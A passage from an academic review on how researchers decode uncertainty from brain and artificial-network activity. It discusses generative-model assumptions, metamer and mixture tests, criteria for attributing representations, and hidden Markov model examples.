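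van Bergen and Jehee (2021), in *TAFKAP*, revised their decoder for the human visual cortex to deal with this. They made two changes, both intended to estimate the generative model more precisely from limited and noisy training data, and report considerably better estimates of the stimulus. Statisticians have general techniques for such problems. Shrinkage pulls the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern, so that chance has less influence on them. Another technique is to fit the model to many resampled versions of the training data and average the resulting posteriors, which widens the final posterior where the fits disagree.

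### The variable that the activations represent

Experimenters usually decode a variable they control, such as the tilt of a grating. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* distinguishes this variable from the latent variable in the brain's own generative model. The two may be quite different, and the paper gives examples in which the difference changes the conclusion.

When contrast rises, a V1 neuron's tuning curve for orientation gets taller but keeps roughly the same shape. If V1 activity consisted of samples of the orientation, the curve should get narrower, because higher contrast would make the samples cluster more tightly around the true orientation. The recordings would then be evidence against a sampling code. But if the samples are of the intensities of small image features, a sampling code predicts roughly the scaling that experimenters observe.

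A similar question arises in MT, a brain area that responds to motion. An unpublished analysis of many MT neurons found that their responses were no more variable when the velocity of the stimulus was more ambiguous. This is evidence against sampling only if the neurons represent velocity, but they may instead represent whether elementary motion patterns are present.

Ujfalussy and Orbán directly compared three codes for uncertainty in the hippocampus. Neurons there are thought to represent past and future locations at different phases of a brain rhythm, and locations further in the future are more uncertain. This let them predict how activity should change with uncertainty without modelling how the animal updates its location. They still had to assume that the neurons represent location, though there is ample evidence that these neurons represent something more general.

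A viewer can be much more uncertain about one such variable than about another. Suppose a sharp picture shows two crossed gratings, at 20 and 70 degrees, and an experimenter secretly picks one by tossing a coin. A viewer asked to report the tilt of the chosen grating has 1 bit of uncertainty about that tilt, but almost none about which features are in the picture. If V1 neurons sample feature intensities, their activity will vary little. A researcher who expected samples of the chosen tilt would wrongly conclude that V1 doesn't use a sampling code. Walker and colleagues warn that such a large difference undermines the decoding approach.

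The same data can also fit two codes. As described earlier, Shivkumar proved that samples of feature intensities can form a linear probabilistic population code for orientation. The result applies to any variable the experimenter uses to generate the pictures.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose that the pictures are gratings of equal contrast with independent Gaussian noise on every pixel. To find the log probability of a picture given a tilt, up to a constant, multiply each pixel by the matching pixel of a clean grating with that tilt, add up the products and divide by the noise variance. In the sampling model, the picture is approximately a sum of features, each weighted by the average activity of one neuron. Replacing the picture with this sum gives, under a flat prior,

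log p(s | r) = Σ hᵢ(s) r̄ᵢ + constant

Here r̄ᵢ is the average of neuron i's samples. The weight hᵢ(s) measures how well the neuron's feature matches a clean grating of tilt s. This is the equation for a linear probabilistic population code.

For example, suppose only tilts of 40 and 50 degrees occur, equally often. The first neuron has a weight of 0.9 for 40 degrees and 0.2 for 50, and the second has the reverse. If their samples average 3 and 1, the log odds in favour of 40 degrees are 0.7 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.4, which is a probability of 0.80. Two researchers can both be right while reporting different uncertainties from these samples. One who assumes a population code for tilt will report the probability of 0.80. One who assumes a sampling code for features will measure how widely the first neuron's samples scatter around 3 and report uncertainty about the intensity of its feature.

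This makes it hard to reject a code, because its supporters can blame failed predictions on the assumed generative model. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* finds that population codes, sampling codes and distributed distributional codes can all explain most of the existing evidence, at least qualitatively. For example, they can all explain why uncertainty decoded from monkeys' V1 predicted the monkeys' choices, so this result is evidence that V1 represents a posterior but not that it uses a particular code. The one possible exception is that spontaneous activity closely resembles the average activity that natural images evoke. Sampling codes predict this directly, but it is harder to explain with the other codes.

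### The prior

A flat prior is wrong if the observer has learned that some tilts are more common than others. Suppose the likelihood function and the observer's prior each have a variance of 20. The posterior then has a variance of 10, so its standard deviation is 3.2 degrees instead of the 4.5 that a flat prior gives.

The researcher could multiply the decoded function by the observer's prior, but this is only correct if the activity doesn't already include the prior. Under the likelihood coding hypothesis, early sensory neurons represent the likelihood function and later areas add the prior. Under the posterior coding hypothesis, early sensory neurons already represent the posterior, perhaps because feedback from higher areas supplies the prior. If posterior coding is true, multiplying by the prior counts it twice and gives a standard deviation of 2.6 degrees, which is too small.

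Kuo and Walker worked out how an experiment could distinguish these hypotheses. The subject sees gratings in two contexts with different priors, and a cue indicates the current context. The same grating should evoke the same activity in both contexts under likelihood coding, but different activity under posterior coding.

The researcher trains two deep networks on the recordings. One, the likelihood decoder, outputs a likelihood function, which the researcher multiplies by the prior for the current context. The other, the posterior decoder, outputs a posterior directly and isn't given the context. The decoder that matches what the neurons encode should have a lower cross-entropy loss.

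Kuo and Walker define the information gap as the expected difference in loss between the best possible versions of the two decoders. For each observation in each context, they compare the correct posterior p with q, the best posterior available from the mismatched decoder. Using q instead of p increases the expected loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log (p / q), summed over all tilts. The information gap is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often each combination of observation and context occurs.

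In the earlier example with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 for 40 degrees, a posterior decoder reading likelihood-coding neurons gave each tilt a probability of one half when a picture fitted both equally well. The resulting loss is 0.53 bits. If the picture leaves no doubt about the tilt, the loss is zero because the prior makes no difference.

For posterior-coding neurons, the mismatch makes decoding worse only when different observations lead to the same posterior in the two contexts. Suppose the ambiguous picture in context A gives a posterior probability of 0.9 for 40 degrees. In context B, a picture 81 times as probable under 40 degrees as under 50 gives the same posterior. Neurons that represent only the posterior respond identically to both pictures, so a likelihood decoder can't recover the right likelihood function for each. Such pairs are fairly rare. In Kuo and Walker's calculations, the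 information gap was up to ten times smaller for posterior coding than for likelihood coding, so an experiment needs more statistical power to confirm posterior coding.

If the priors are too similar, the hypotheses make nearly the same predictions, but if they are too far apart, few gratings appear in both contexts. For low-contrast gratings and bell-shaped priors, a good compromise was to centre the priors about 30 degrees apart and give each a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. Heavy-tailed priors, which make extreme tilts more common, were a poor choice because the gap for posterior coding was zero almost everywhere.

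Kuo and Walker tested the theory on simulated neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves and Poisson noise. As they added neurons and trials, the difference between the trained decoders approached the calculated gap. The theory's predictions were also accurate for different priors and contrasts, and for neurons with a more realistic noise model. These simulations support the mathematics, but they aren't evidence about which of the two hypotheses is true of brains, because Kuo and Walker built each simulated population to follow one of them.

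Existing recordings can't settle the question because most experiments use only one context. With a single uniform prior, the likelihood function and the posterior have the same shape, so the information gap is zero. Kuo and Walker trained both decoders on 169 recording sessions from the Allen Brain Observatory and found no significant difference (0.0024 ± 0.064, p = 0.63). The theory predicts this result, but two poorly trained decoders could also have performed equally well. Recordings from two contexts would be a much stronger test.

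### Tests of the generative model

Most research assumes a generative model and then tests neural codes. In *How to test Bayesian models using neural data*, Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner (2025) propose testing the generative model first, using metamers, which are different stimuli that produce the same posterior under that model. If the model is right, neurons that represent this posterior should respond identically to all of them, whatever code they use.

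One of their examples is a model in which the brain infers how a patch of dots moves relative to its surroundings. A patch moving right at 10 degrees per second, in surroundings moving right at 4, has a relative speed of 6. So does a patch moving right at 8 in surroundings moving right at 2. If the posterior over relative velocity is the same for both, neurons that represent it should respond the same way to both.

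The test assumes that the neurons represent nothing except this posterior. If they also respond to absolute speed, they will distinguish the two stimuli even if the brain does infer relative velocity. Neurons that don't respond to motion will pass the test, so the researcher also has to check that stimuli with different posteriors produce different responses. Lengyel and colleagues generalise the test by checking whether the differences between posteriors match the differences between responses across many pairs of stimuli.

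If a generative model passes, the researcher can use what they call the mixture method to test the code. This requires a stimulus whose posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors for other stimuli. Suppose one picture gives a probability of 0.5 for 40 degrees, a second gives 0.9, and a test picture gives 0.7, halfway between them. The three codes make different predictions for the test picture:

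- In a distributed distributional code, average activity is a linear function of the posterior. A neuron that fires 10 spikes on average for the first picture and 18 for the second should fire 14 for the test picture.
- In a sampling code, the average should also be halfway between. In addition, the distribution of responses to the test picture should match the distribution obtained by pooling equal numbers of responses to the other two.
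- In a linear probabilistic population code, neither rule holds in general. If a neuron's average activity is 10 times the log odds, it fires 0 spikes for the first picture and 22 for the second. The halfway point is 11, but the log odds for a probability of 0.7 require 8.5.

If a mixture test fails, either the generative model or the assumed code could be wrong. *A General Method for Testing Bayesian Models with Neural Data* (Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner, 2023), an earlier presentation of the method, used it to test generative models by assuming that the code was linear in the posterior, which excludes population codes. The metamer test doesn't need this assumption, which is a good reason to do it first.

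Most demonstrations of these methods use simulated data. For MT, a generative model was fitted to people's judgements of motion and used to predict the average activity of neurons. This is a strict test because fixing the model with behavioural data in advance leaves less freedom to adjust it after seeing the recordings.

Another test doesn't require knowing which variable the neurons represent. If an observer's generative model is accurate, the average of its posteriors across natural inputs equals its prior. Berkes and colleagues recorded from the V1 of ferrets and used spontaneous activity in the dark as a measure of the prior. In mature animals, this activity was statistically indistinguishable from the average activity that natural stimuli evoked. The test assumes that the visual system treats darkness as providing no information. If it treats darkness as evidence that no features are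 present, the spontaneous activity isn't a sample from the prior.

Researchers can also compare several complete models, each with its own latent variable, prior and code. Walker and colleagues recommend this over testing one model at a time. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* adds that a model should explain tuning, variability and behaviour with the same assumptions in more than one task. Any behaviour can be optimal under some generative model, so a good fit to one task is weak evidence for a model.

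Switching off a brain area could help to distinguish a sampling code from a population code. In a sampling code, silence represents certainty that a feature is absent, so activity in areas that represent related variables should become less variable. Silence in a population code instead conveys no information, so those areas should become less certain and their average activity should fall.

### The same tests in artificial networks

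Several of these tests are easier to run on artificial networks because researchers can generate as many inputs as they like. They can calculate the posterior for millions of candidate inputs under an assumed model and select those that form metamers or mixtures. The 2023 presentation by Lengyel and colleagues lists unit activity in artificial networks among the kinds of data that suit the mixture method.

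In a deterministic network, two different inputs will almost never produce exactly the same activations, so the researcher has to check whether metamers produce much more similar activations than other pairs of inputs do. The mixture test can still show whether activations are a linear function of the posterior, but it can't use the spread of responses to identify a sampling code, because each input produces only one response.

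Calibration checks work without modification as long as the researcher knows the right answers and tests the decoder on new inputs like those it is meant for. A decoder calibrated on clear pictures may be overconfident on blurred ones.

Priors are also easy to manipulate, because the researcher controls the training data. For example, a researcher can train a network on two contexts, with a cue that identifies the context. But if the cue remains decodable from the activations, a flexible posterior decoder could combine the likelihood with the context to compute the posterior itself. The decoder would then perform well on likelihood-coding activations, and the information gap would disappear. Kuo and Walker's calculation assumes that likelihood-coding activity contains no information about the prior, so researchers first have to check whether they can decode the cue. If they can, they should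 examine units that don't carry it.

### When the outside estimate comes from a model

The correlational approach doesn't assume a code for the latent state, but it depends on a generative model if u(I) comes from an ideal observer. Suppose people hear a sequence of A and B tones and estimate the probability of A. An observer who believes this probability never changes will use every tone. Starting with a flat prior, this observer has a posterior standard deviation of 0.14 after 5 As in 10 tones, and 0.05 after 50 in 100.

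Another observer believes that the probability can change and, as a simple approximation, uses only the last 10 tones. This observer's standard deviation is 0.14 when 5 of those tones were A and 0.10 when 9 were, however long the experiment has lasted.

The choice of observer affects which brain regions a study finds. The first observer's uncertainty declines steadily, so it will correlate with any signal that drifts downwards during the session, including one caused by fatigue. The second observer's uncertainty rises and falls with the recent tones, and a region that represents it might show no relation to the first observer's uncertainty. A researcher should therefore repeat the search with each plausible observer.

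Simple proxies need weaker assumptions. A researcher who uses contrast as u(I) has to assume that lower contrast makes people more uncertain, but doesn't have to assume by how much.

Researchers can use behaviour to detect that they have assumed the wrong ideal observer. If neural activity still predicts behaviour after they remove everything that u(I) explains, the brain may compute uncertainty differently from the assumed model, as Walker and colleagues point out. Internal noise, attention or biases could also produce this result, so the next step is to test whether another observer model explains the remaining activity.

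### A procedure for checking robustness

A researcher could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before looking at the relation with behaviour, write down the assumed latent variable, noise model, prior and set of inputs. For each, list the plausible alternatives, such as independent spikes and bursts, tilt and feature intensities, or a flat prior and a learned one. Do the same for the ideal observer if u(I) comes from one.

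2. Fit each decoder on one set of trials and test it on another. For decoders of the same latent variable, compare the average log probability that they give to its true value. In the burst example, the decoder that assumes independent spikes would do about 1.2 bits worse per trial than the correct one, even though both give the same estimates. Then check calibration separately for narrow and wide posteriors, and within each condition.

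3. Discard the models that clearly fail, and repeat the main analysis with all the others. Report the whole range of results, not just the result from the model with the best fit. If u(r) predicts confidence with a correlation of 0.3 under one noise model and 0.02 under another that fits equally well, the data don't support a firm conclusion.

4. Match the claim to what the models agree on. If they rank trials in nearly the same order but disagree about the widths, the researcher can claim that uncertainty was higher on some trials than on others, but not that it was 4.5 degrees on a particular trial.

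5. Choose new inputs for which the remaining models make different predictions. Metamers can test the latent variable, mixtures can test the code, and two contexts can test whether the activity includes the prior. Calculate the expected differences in advance to find out how many trials the experiment needs.

6. Run the surviving models on the new data without refitting the assumptions under test. Where they still disagree about the uncertainty, report a separate value for each model, and treat whether the brain or network uses any of these models as a separate question.

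## Whose uncertainty is decoded: the observer's or the network's

Suppose that a researcher has made no mistakes. The generative model is accurate, the decoder is calibrated, and on one trial it gives the tilt of a grating with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Anyone who knew only these activations ought to be uncertain about the tilt by 5 degrees. It doesn't follow that the brain or network represents an uncertainty of 5 degrees, or any uncertainty at all. The argument has four steps:

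1. If activations depend on a latent state, anyone who knows how they depend on it can use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over that state.
2. The calculation needs only p(r | s), a prior and the observed activations. It makes no difference what the rest of the system does with the activations.
3. The calculation therefore also works for things that have no uncertainty of their own, such as a thermometer, the pixels of a photograph or an untrained network.
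4. So a researcher who can decode an uncertainty from a system hasn't yet shown that the system represents one.

Suppose a thermometer's readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees at 10 °C and 1 degree at 40 °C. A user who knows how the scatter varies with temperature can calculate a well-calibrated uncertainty for every reading, about 0.1 degrees for a reading of 10 °C and about 1 degree for a reading of 40 °C. This uncertainty is the user's, because the thermometer contains only a column of liquid whose height depends on the temperature.

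Three users could also get three different uncertainties from the same reading of 40. The first has no other information and is uncertain by 1 degree. The second already expected about 38 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so estimates 39 degrees with an uncertainty of 0.7 degrees. The third wrongly believes that the error is always 0.1 degrees. The thermometer is in the same state each time, so the uncertainty belongs to the users.

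The same is true of a noisy photograph of a grating, and of an untrained network that receives the photograph as input. If a layer of a deterministic network gives every picture different activations r, then r identifies the picture I exactly, and p(s | r) = p(s | I). An ideal decoder would find the same uncertainty at every such layer, before and after training. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* gives the equivalent result for language: under a mild assumption, the activations of models such as BERT carry exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Real decoders have limited power, so they may do better on a trained network.

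*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition of explaining representation by the carrying of information, as smoke carries information about fire. By that standard, the thermometer would represent its own error, because a reading of 40 carries the information that the error is about 1 degree. But the photograph would also represent uncertainty about the grating, and the claim that a brain does so would tell us very little about the brain.

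### Bayesian decoding and Bayesian encoding

*Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding* (Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues, 2020) develops the distinction between Bayesian encoding and Bayesian decoding, which bears on whose posterior a researcher has found. In Bayesian decoding, theorists take the activity as given and study the uncertainty of a decoder that observes it. The decoder usually estimates something the experimenter chose, such as tilt.

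In Bayesian encoding, theorists assume that the brain has an internal generative model with its own latent variables, x. For each picture I, this model implies a posterior p_b(x | I), where b marks a probability in the brain's model. Sensory neurons compute and represent an approximation to this posterior. Since the posterior doesn't depend on how the neurons respond, they can approximate it well or badly.

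Lange and colleagues use "decoding" in a narrower sense than the one defined earlier. That earlier definition also covers studies of sampling codes, but they mostly class sampling models of sensory neurons as Bayesian encoding.

The same activity can support different conclusions under the two perspectives. In the earlier example of two V1 neurons, samples that averaged 3 and 1 gave a probability of 0.80 that the tilt was 40 degrees rather than 50. Because that calculation used only the averages, a researcher would decode the same probability if the neurons didn't sample and their activity were simply the brain's best estimate of each feature's intensity, 3 and 1. Lange and colleagues note more generally that neurons carrying only the mean or the most probable value of each feature would form a linear probabilistic population code for tilt. These neurons would represent no uncertainty about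 the features, but a researcher could still decode a posterior over tilt from them.

The decoder's weights also depend on the experiment. In the model of Lange and colleagues, they depend on how well each neuron's feature matches the images the experimenter generates, so they differ for large gratings, small gratings, and pictures of a house. A researcher can fit new weights for each set of images, but a later brain area would have to learn them separately for each task. Until it did, the researcher could decode the posterior over tilt but that area could not.

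Lange and colleagues suggest calling Bayesian decoding the weak form of the Bayesian brain hypothesis and Bayesian encoding the strong form. They count near-optimal behaviour, and experiments such as Walker's with monkeys, as support for the weak form. Neither is direct evidence that the brain performs inference in an internal model. But even the weak form is a claim about the brain, because the decoder it describes is a later stage of the brain's own processing rather than a researcher's analysis.

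### Whether the rest of the system reads the activity

In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), Romain Brette criticises describing neurons as coding for properties of the world. A tuning curve relates a neuron's activity to a property that the experimenter varies while keeping others constant. The experimenter knows those properties, but the rest of the brain receives only the spikes. For example, a neuron might fire 10 spikes on average when a low-contrast grating has its preferred tilt, and also when a higher-contrast grating is tilted 20 degrees away from it. An experimenter who set the contrast can tell these cases apart, but another neuron that receives only the 10 spikes can't.

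Population codes partly answer this objection. In the Poisson code described earlier, contrast multiplies the average activity of every neuron by the same factor, and the decoder can compute both the estimate of the tilt and its variance without knowing the contrast. As Lange and colleagues explain, a decoder for such a code can ignore any nuisance variable that only scales the tuning curves. The decoder must still account for variables that change the shape of the curves, and natural scenes vary in many ways that a laboratory grating doesn't.

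In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein object to the "decoder's dictum", their name for the common inference that decoding information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. They argue that a classifier may exploit information that the brain never uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar objection to probes of artificial networks, because correlations are easy to find and don't guarantee that the activations specifically represent the state of affairs in question.

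Many researchers respond by relating the decoded information to behaviour. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that correlation and an effect on behaviour are not enough, even together, to show that neural activity represents uncertainty. For example, the pixels on the screen in a tilt experiment carry information about the tilt, and adding noise to them widens p(s | I) and makes the viewer less certain. Yet the viewer's uncertainty is not on the screen, because the visual system still has to work it out from the pixels. Similarly, an early stage of the visual system could carry information from which later stages still have to work out the uncertainty.

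Researchers who defend decoding have three replies. The first is that later stages receive the same activity and could decode it in the same way. This is more plausible if the decoding is simple, such as a weighted sum of spike counts, which neurons can easily compute. But it only shows that a later stage could use the decoded posterior, not that it does.

Their best evidence comes from the test with a constant stimulus. If u(r) predicts behaviour even when the stimulus stays the same, something inside the person varies with the decoded width and is related to what the person does. The thermometer lacks this, since no part of it behaves more cautiously at 40 °C. However, the earlier worry about lapses of attention remains, and the test can't be used on a deterministic network.

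Training a network with a strictly proper scoring rule favours outputs that match the correct posterior. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's actual probability gives a better expected score than reporting any other. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a payment based on one such rule, the Brier score. Someone who reports a probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If the correct probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 79 cents on average, reporting 0.5 earns 75, and reporting 1 earns 70. Training can adjust a network's parameters to improve a score of this kind, and the cross-entropy loss is also strictly proper.

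This gives a trained network a history that an untrained one lacks, in which better calibrated outputs led to changes in its parameters. It doesn't settle how the network produces those outputs, since a table listing the right probability for every training input would get the same score. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against drawing conclusions about how a system works from its training objective, but they are rejecting the opposite inference, that a network can't track truth because its objective is only to predict text. They point out that humans track truth in some domains although natural selection favoured reproduction.

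### Conditions for attributing a representation

Several authors have proposed conditions stricter than decodability. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* gives a demanding definition, under which activity represents a probability distribution if some mapping links activity to distributions and later computations are consistent with both that mapping and the rules of probability. For example, a brain that met this definition would rely less on an estimate when the mapping assigned that estimate a wider distribution.

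*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a language model's activations represent a property of the input, which also make sense for other networks. The activations must carry *information* about the property, the network must *use* that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to *misrepresent* the property. Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for a representation to resemble a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

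In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024), Pohl, Walker and colleagues define the criteria that the 2023 review of uncertainty used, and they define three of them in terms of information theory. They refined the framework in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026).

| Requirement | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | Pohl and colleagues |
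|---|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the feature | Information | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
| The system uses it | Use | Use | Functionality |
| The activations can be wrong about it | Misrepresentation | No separate requirement | No separate requirement |
| The result holds in other contexts | No separate requirement | Coherence and uniformity | Invariance |
| Little else drives the activations | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | Specificity |

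#### Information

Carrying information is the easiest requirement to meet. Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity as the mutual information between the feature and the activations, divided by the entropy of the feature:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s) = 1 − H(s | r) / H(s)

If four tilts are equally common, the entropy H(s) is 2 bits. If an ideal decoder's posterior, computed from the activations, has an average entropy of 0.5 bits, the activations remove 1.5 of the 2 bits, and the sensitivity is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Sensitivity to tilt is high when the average decoded uncertainty is low. It measures how much an observer could learn about the tilt from the activations, but doesn't show whether the network represents its own remaining uncertainty.

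To apply the measure to uncertainty, a researcher has to replace s with u. The thermometer still passes, because its reading determines its error.

#### Use

Harding tests whether a system uses information about a property by intervening on the activations to make the property harder to decode, while leaving them otherwise unchanged. If the system then performs its task worse, it was using the information. Because nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention must increase the entropy of the predictions from every successful probe that plausibly models the later layers, for example every linear probe that is no larger than it needs to be.

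For a probe that predicts tilt, this entropy is a decoded uncertainty, so the intervention works by increasing u(r). But a drop in performance only shows that the network uses information about tilt. Suppose the intervention raises the entropy from 0.5 to 0.9 bits, and the network makes more errors but answers as readily as before. In that case, the network was using its estimate of the tilt but not its uncertainty. To show that the network uses uncertainty, an intervention would have to widen the posterior without moving its centre and change how readily the network answers.

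Activity can also be related to uncertainty without representing it. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. Activity might spill over into an area that plays no part in judging ripeness, or another area might monitor the person's decision to eat the apple. Activity in both areas would be related to ripeness, but neither area would function as a representation of it.

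#### Misrepresentation

Harding requires the possibility of error because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. One of her examples is a language model that judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. An activation misrepresents a property if it leads later layers to process the input as having that property when the input lacks it.

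Asking whether a system could be wrong is particularly useful for uncertainty. A researcher who inverts the true p(r | s) with the right prior gets the correct posterior over s given r. Because that posterior is by definition what the activations justify believing, it can't be overconfident, whereas real observers can be, as people seem to be about sounds. If no state of a system would count as being wrong about its own uncertainty, the decoded uncertainty is probably only the researcher's.

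Suppose the thermometer instead has a digital display that reads "40.0 ± 0.1", and a connected heater uses the second number to set how close to a safety limit it may go. The true error at 40 °C is 1 degree, so the display understates the error and the heater goes too close to the limit. This thermometer differs from the original because it contains an estimate of its own error, which can be wrong and which the heater uses.

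*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the criteria for diagnosing representations don't need to include misrepresentation, because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. This may be right for properties such as part of speech, where the activations can match or fail to match an independent fact. The misrepresentation criterion matters more for uncertainty, because it separates the system's estimate from a posterior that is correct by construction.

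#### Coherence and uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein explain why a probe's accuracy isn't enough by itself. Researchers had trained probes on a language model's activations to distinguish true from false statements, using datasets without negated sentences. The probes were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but this fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even when the training data included some negated sentences. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original data.

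Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to obey the rules of logic and probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same for differently worded sentences with the same meaning. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for even and odd should add up to one. Uniformity requires the same decoding scheme to work in different domains. If high activation means "true" for statements about cities but "false" for statements about numbers, the representation is not uniform.

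Herrmann and Levinstein point out that coherence alone is too weak a test, because many other properties satisfy it, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. It is weaker still for a posterior over tilts. Bayes' rule produces probabilities that add up to one whatever activations the researcher inserts, so the result is coherent even for the thermometer. To learn anything about the system from coherence, a researcher would have to compare separately trained readouts, such as one that gives the probability of every tilt and one that only judges whether the tilt exceeds 45 degrees.

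### A network that only behaves as if it were uncertain

Suppose a network receives pictures of noisy gratings and can report the tilt or decline to answer. The correct posterior over the tilt has a standard deviation of 40/(c√n) degrees, where c is the contrast in per cent and n is the number of gratings in the picture, all with the same tilt and independent noise. The rewards make it worth answering when the standard deviation is below 5 degrees. Every training picture has one grating, so the best policy during training is to answer when the contrast is above 8 per cent.

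The network learns exactly this rule, and on every training picture it declines when a Bayesian observer would. Koblinger and colleagues pointed out that sensible behaviour doesn't require a posterior. The network behaves as if it were uncertain about faint gratings, but it may contain only a contrast measurement and a cut-off.

A researcher who tests only single gratings won't detect the shortcut with Harding's first two criteria. A probe can predict the correct standard deviation from the activations because contrast determines it, so the network carries information about uncertainty. If the researcher removes the information about contrast, the network declines at the wrong times, so it also uses the information about uncertainty.

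On new pictures, the network behaves differently from a Bayesian observer. With four gratings at 5 per cent contrast, the correct standard deviation is 40/(5 × 2) = 4 degrees, so a Bayesian observer would answer, but the network declines. The network also declines to answer a single grating at 5 per cent contrast when a cue narrows the prior to a standard deviation of 4 degrees, although a Bayesian observer would answer because the posterior then has a standard deviation of 3.6 degrees.

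These failures can be described in two ways: the network misrepresents its uncertainty as 8 degrees, or it correctly represents a contrast of 5 per cent and applies a rule that no longer suits the task. It is hard to choose between these descriptions using Harding's criteria, because the criteria make representation relative to a task, and the descriptions agree on the original task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this relativity makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explanation.

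The other proposals support the second description. Pohl and colleagues warn that a measure of sensitivity can be misleading when researchers leave out a relevant feature, which here is contrast. Among pictures of equal contrast, the activity that drives the decision to decline no longer varies with uncertainty. The network also fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, because the same readout doesn't work when uncertainty depends on the number of gratings or on the prior.

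Changing the rewards would not have revealed the problem, because a Bayesian observer and the network would each have to change only one cut-off. If answering became worthwhile only when uncertainty was below 4 degrees, the observer would lower its cut-off from 5 degrees to 4, and the network would raise its cut-off from 8 per cent contrast to 10. To reveal the problem, the test has to include sources of uncertainty that the shortcut ignores.

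The distinction between a shortcut and a representation becomes less clear when training is more varied. Suppose the network is now trained on one, two or four gratings at a time. It could learn a separate contrast cut-off for each number, or it could multiply the contrast, c, by √n, where n is the number of gratings, and use a single cut-off for the result. Both methods give the same answers in training. For nine gratings, a number that was not used in training, the correct contrast cut-off is 2.7 per cent, and the second method gives this cut-off without further learning.

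If a network computes c√n, which is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, and uses it to decide both whether to answer and how heavily to weigh the prior, it is hard to deny that the network represents uncertainty. It still wouldn't represent a full posterior over tilts, but a scalar summary of uncertainty is also a representation of uncertainty. The computation can also be correctly described as a direct rule from inputs to outputs, since every deterministic network computes such a rule. Whether the network represents uncertainty therefore depends on whether an intermediate step in the computation plays the role of uncertainty in more than one situation.

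### The same problem in correlational studies

Correlational studies have the same problem when u(I) comes from an ideal observer, even though they don't invert p(r | s). In that case, u(I) is the uncertainty of an observer that exists only in the researcher's calculations. A correlation with brain activity shows that the activity varies with u(I), but many simple functions of the input also vary with u(I).

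In the earlier example, people listened to a sequence of A and B tones, and an observer estimated the probability of A from the last 10. If m is the observer's estimate, the variance of the posterior is m(1 − m)/13. This variance is largest when both tones are equally common and falls as one becomes more common than the other.

A neuron that adapts to repeated sounds responds more strongly when a tone differs from the one before. If the tones are independent and A has probability p, the tone changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50 per cent when p is 0.5 and 18 per cent when p is 0.9. The neuron's average activity therefore rises and falls with the ideal observer's variance, although the neuron retains information about only one earlier tone and nothing in the circuit needs to estimate a probability. Reporting that this neuron represents uncertainty about p would be the same mistake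 as attributing an uncertainty of 1 degree to the thermometer.

Some researchers calculate u(I) with more realistic models, such as those Walker and colleagues mention, which include assumptions about how sensory systems break the input down into features. These models can bring the calculated uncertainty closer to the participant's. But u(I) is still calculated from the input, and a good match doesn't show that the participant's brain performs that calculation.

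Using u(b) changes the attribution, because confidence ratings come from the participant. If participants are less confident when the tones are mixed, the uncertainty is not only the researcher's. The activity that correlates with their ratings might still come from the adapting neuron, or from a region that monitors the response after the decision. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could compare sequences with equal numbers of As and Bs but different numbers of changes, such as AAAAABBBBB and ABABABABAB. An observer who treats the last 10 tones as independent is equally uncertain after both, but the adapting neuron is exposed to one change in the first sequence and nine in the second.

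## Small networks for which the correct posterior is known

The contrast shortcut was easy to expose because the example specified how the network worked. Researchers come closest to knowing this about a real network when they train a small one on data from a process they wrote themselves. They know the true generative model, so they can calculate the correct belief after every input, and a mismatch between that belief and a probe's output can't be due to a mistaken noise model or prior. They can also train many copies of the network, compare them with untrained copies and change any activation. But the calculated belief is still an ideal observer's, so finding it in the activations doesn't by itself show that the network holds that belief.

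### Uncertainty about the state and about the next symbol

Many of these studies use a hidden Markov model, a process with a hidden state that changes at random with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0.

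An observer who starts with an even prior and sees a 1 should assign a probability of 0.8 to state A having emitted it. The state may then switch, so the probability that the next state is A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64. The observer therefore has 0.83 bits of uncertainty about the next state and 0.94 bits about the next symbol.

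| Symbols so far | Probability that the next state is A | Entropy (bits) | Probability that the next symbol is 1 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
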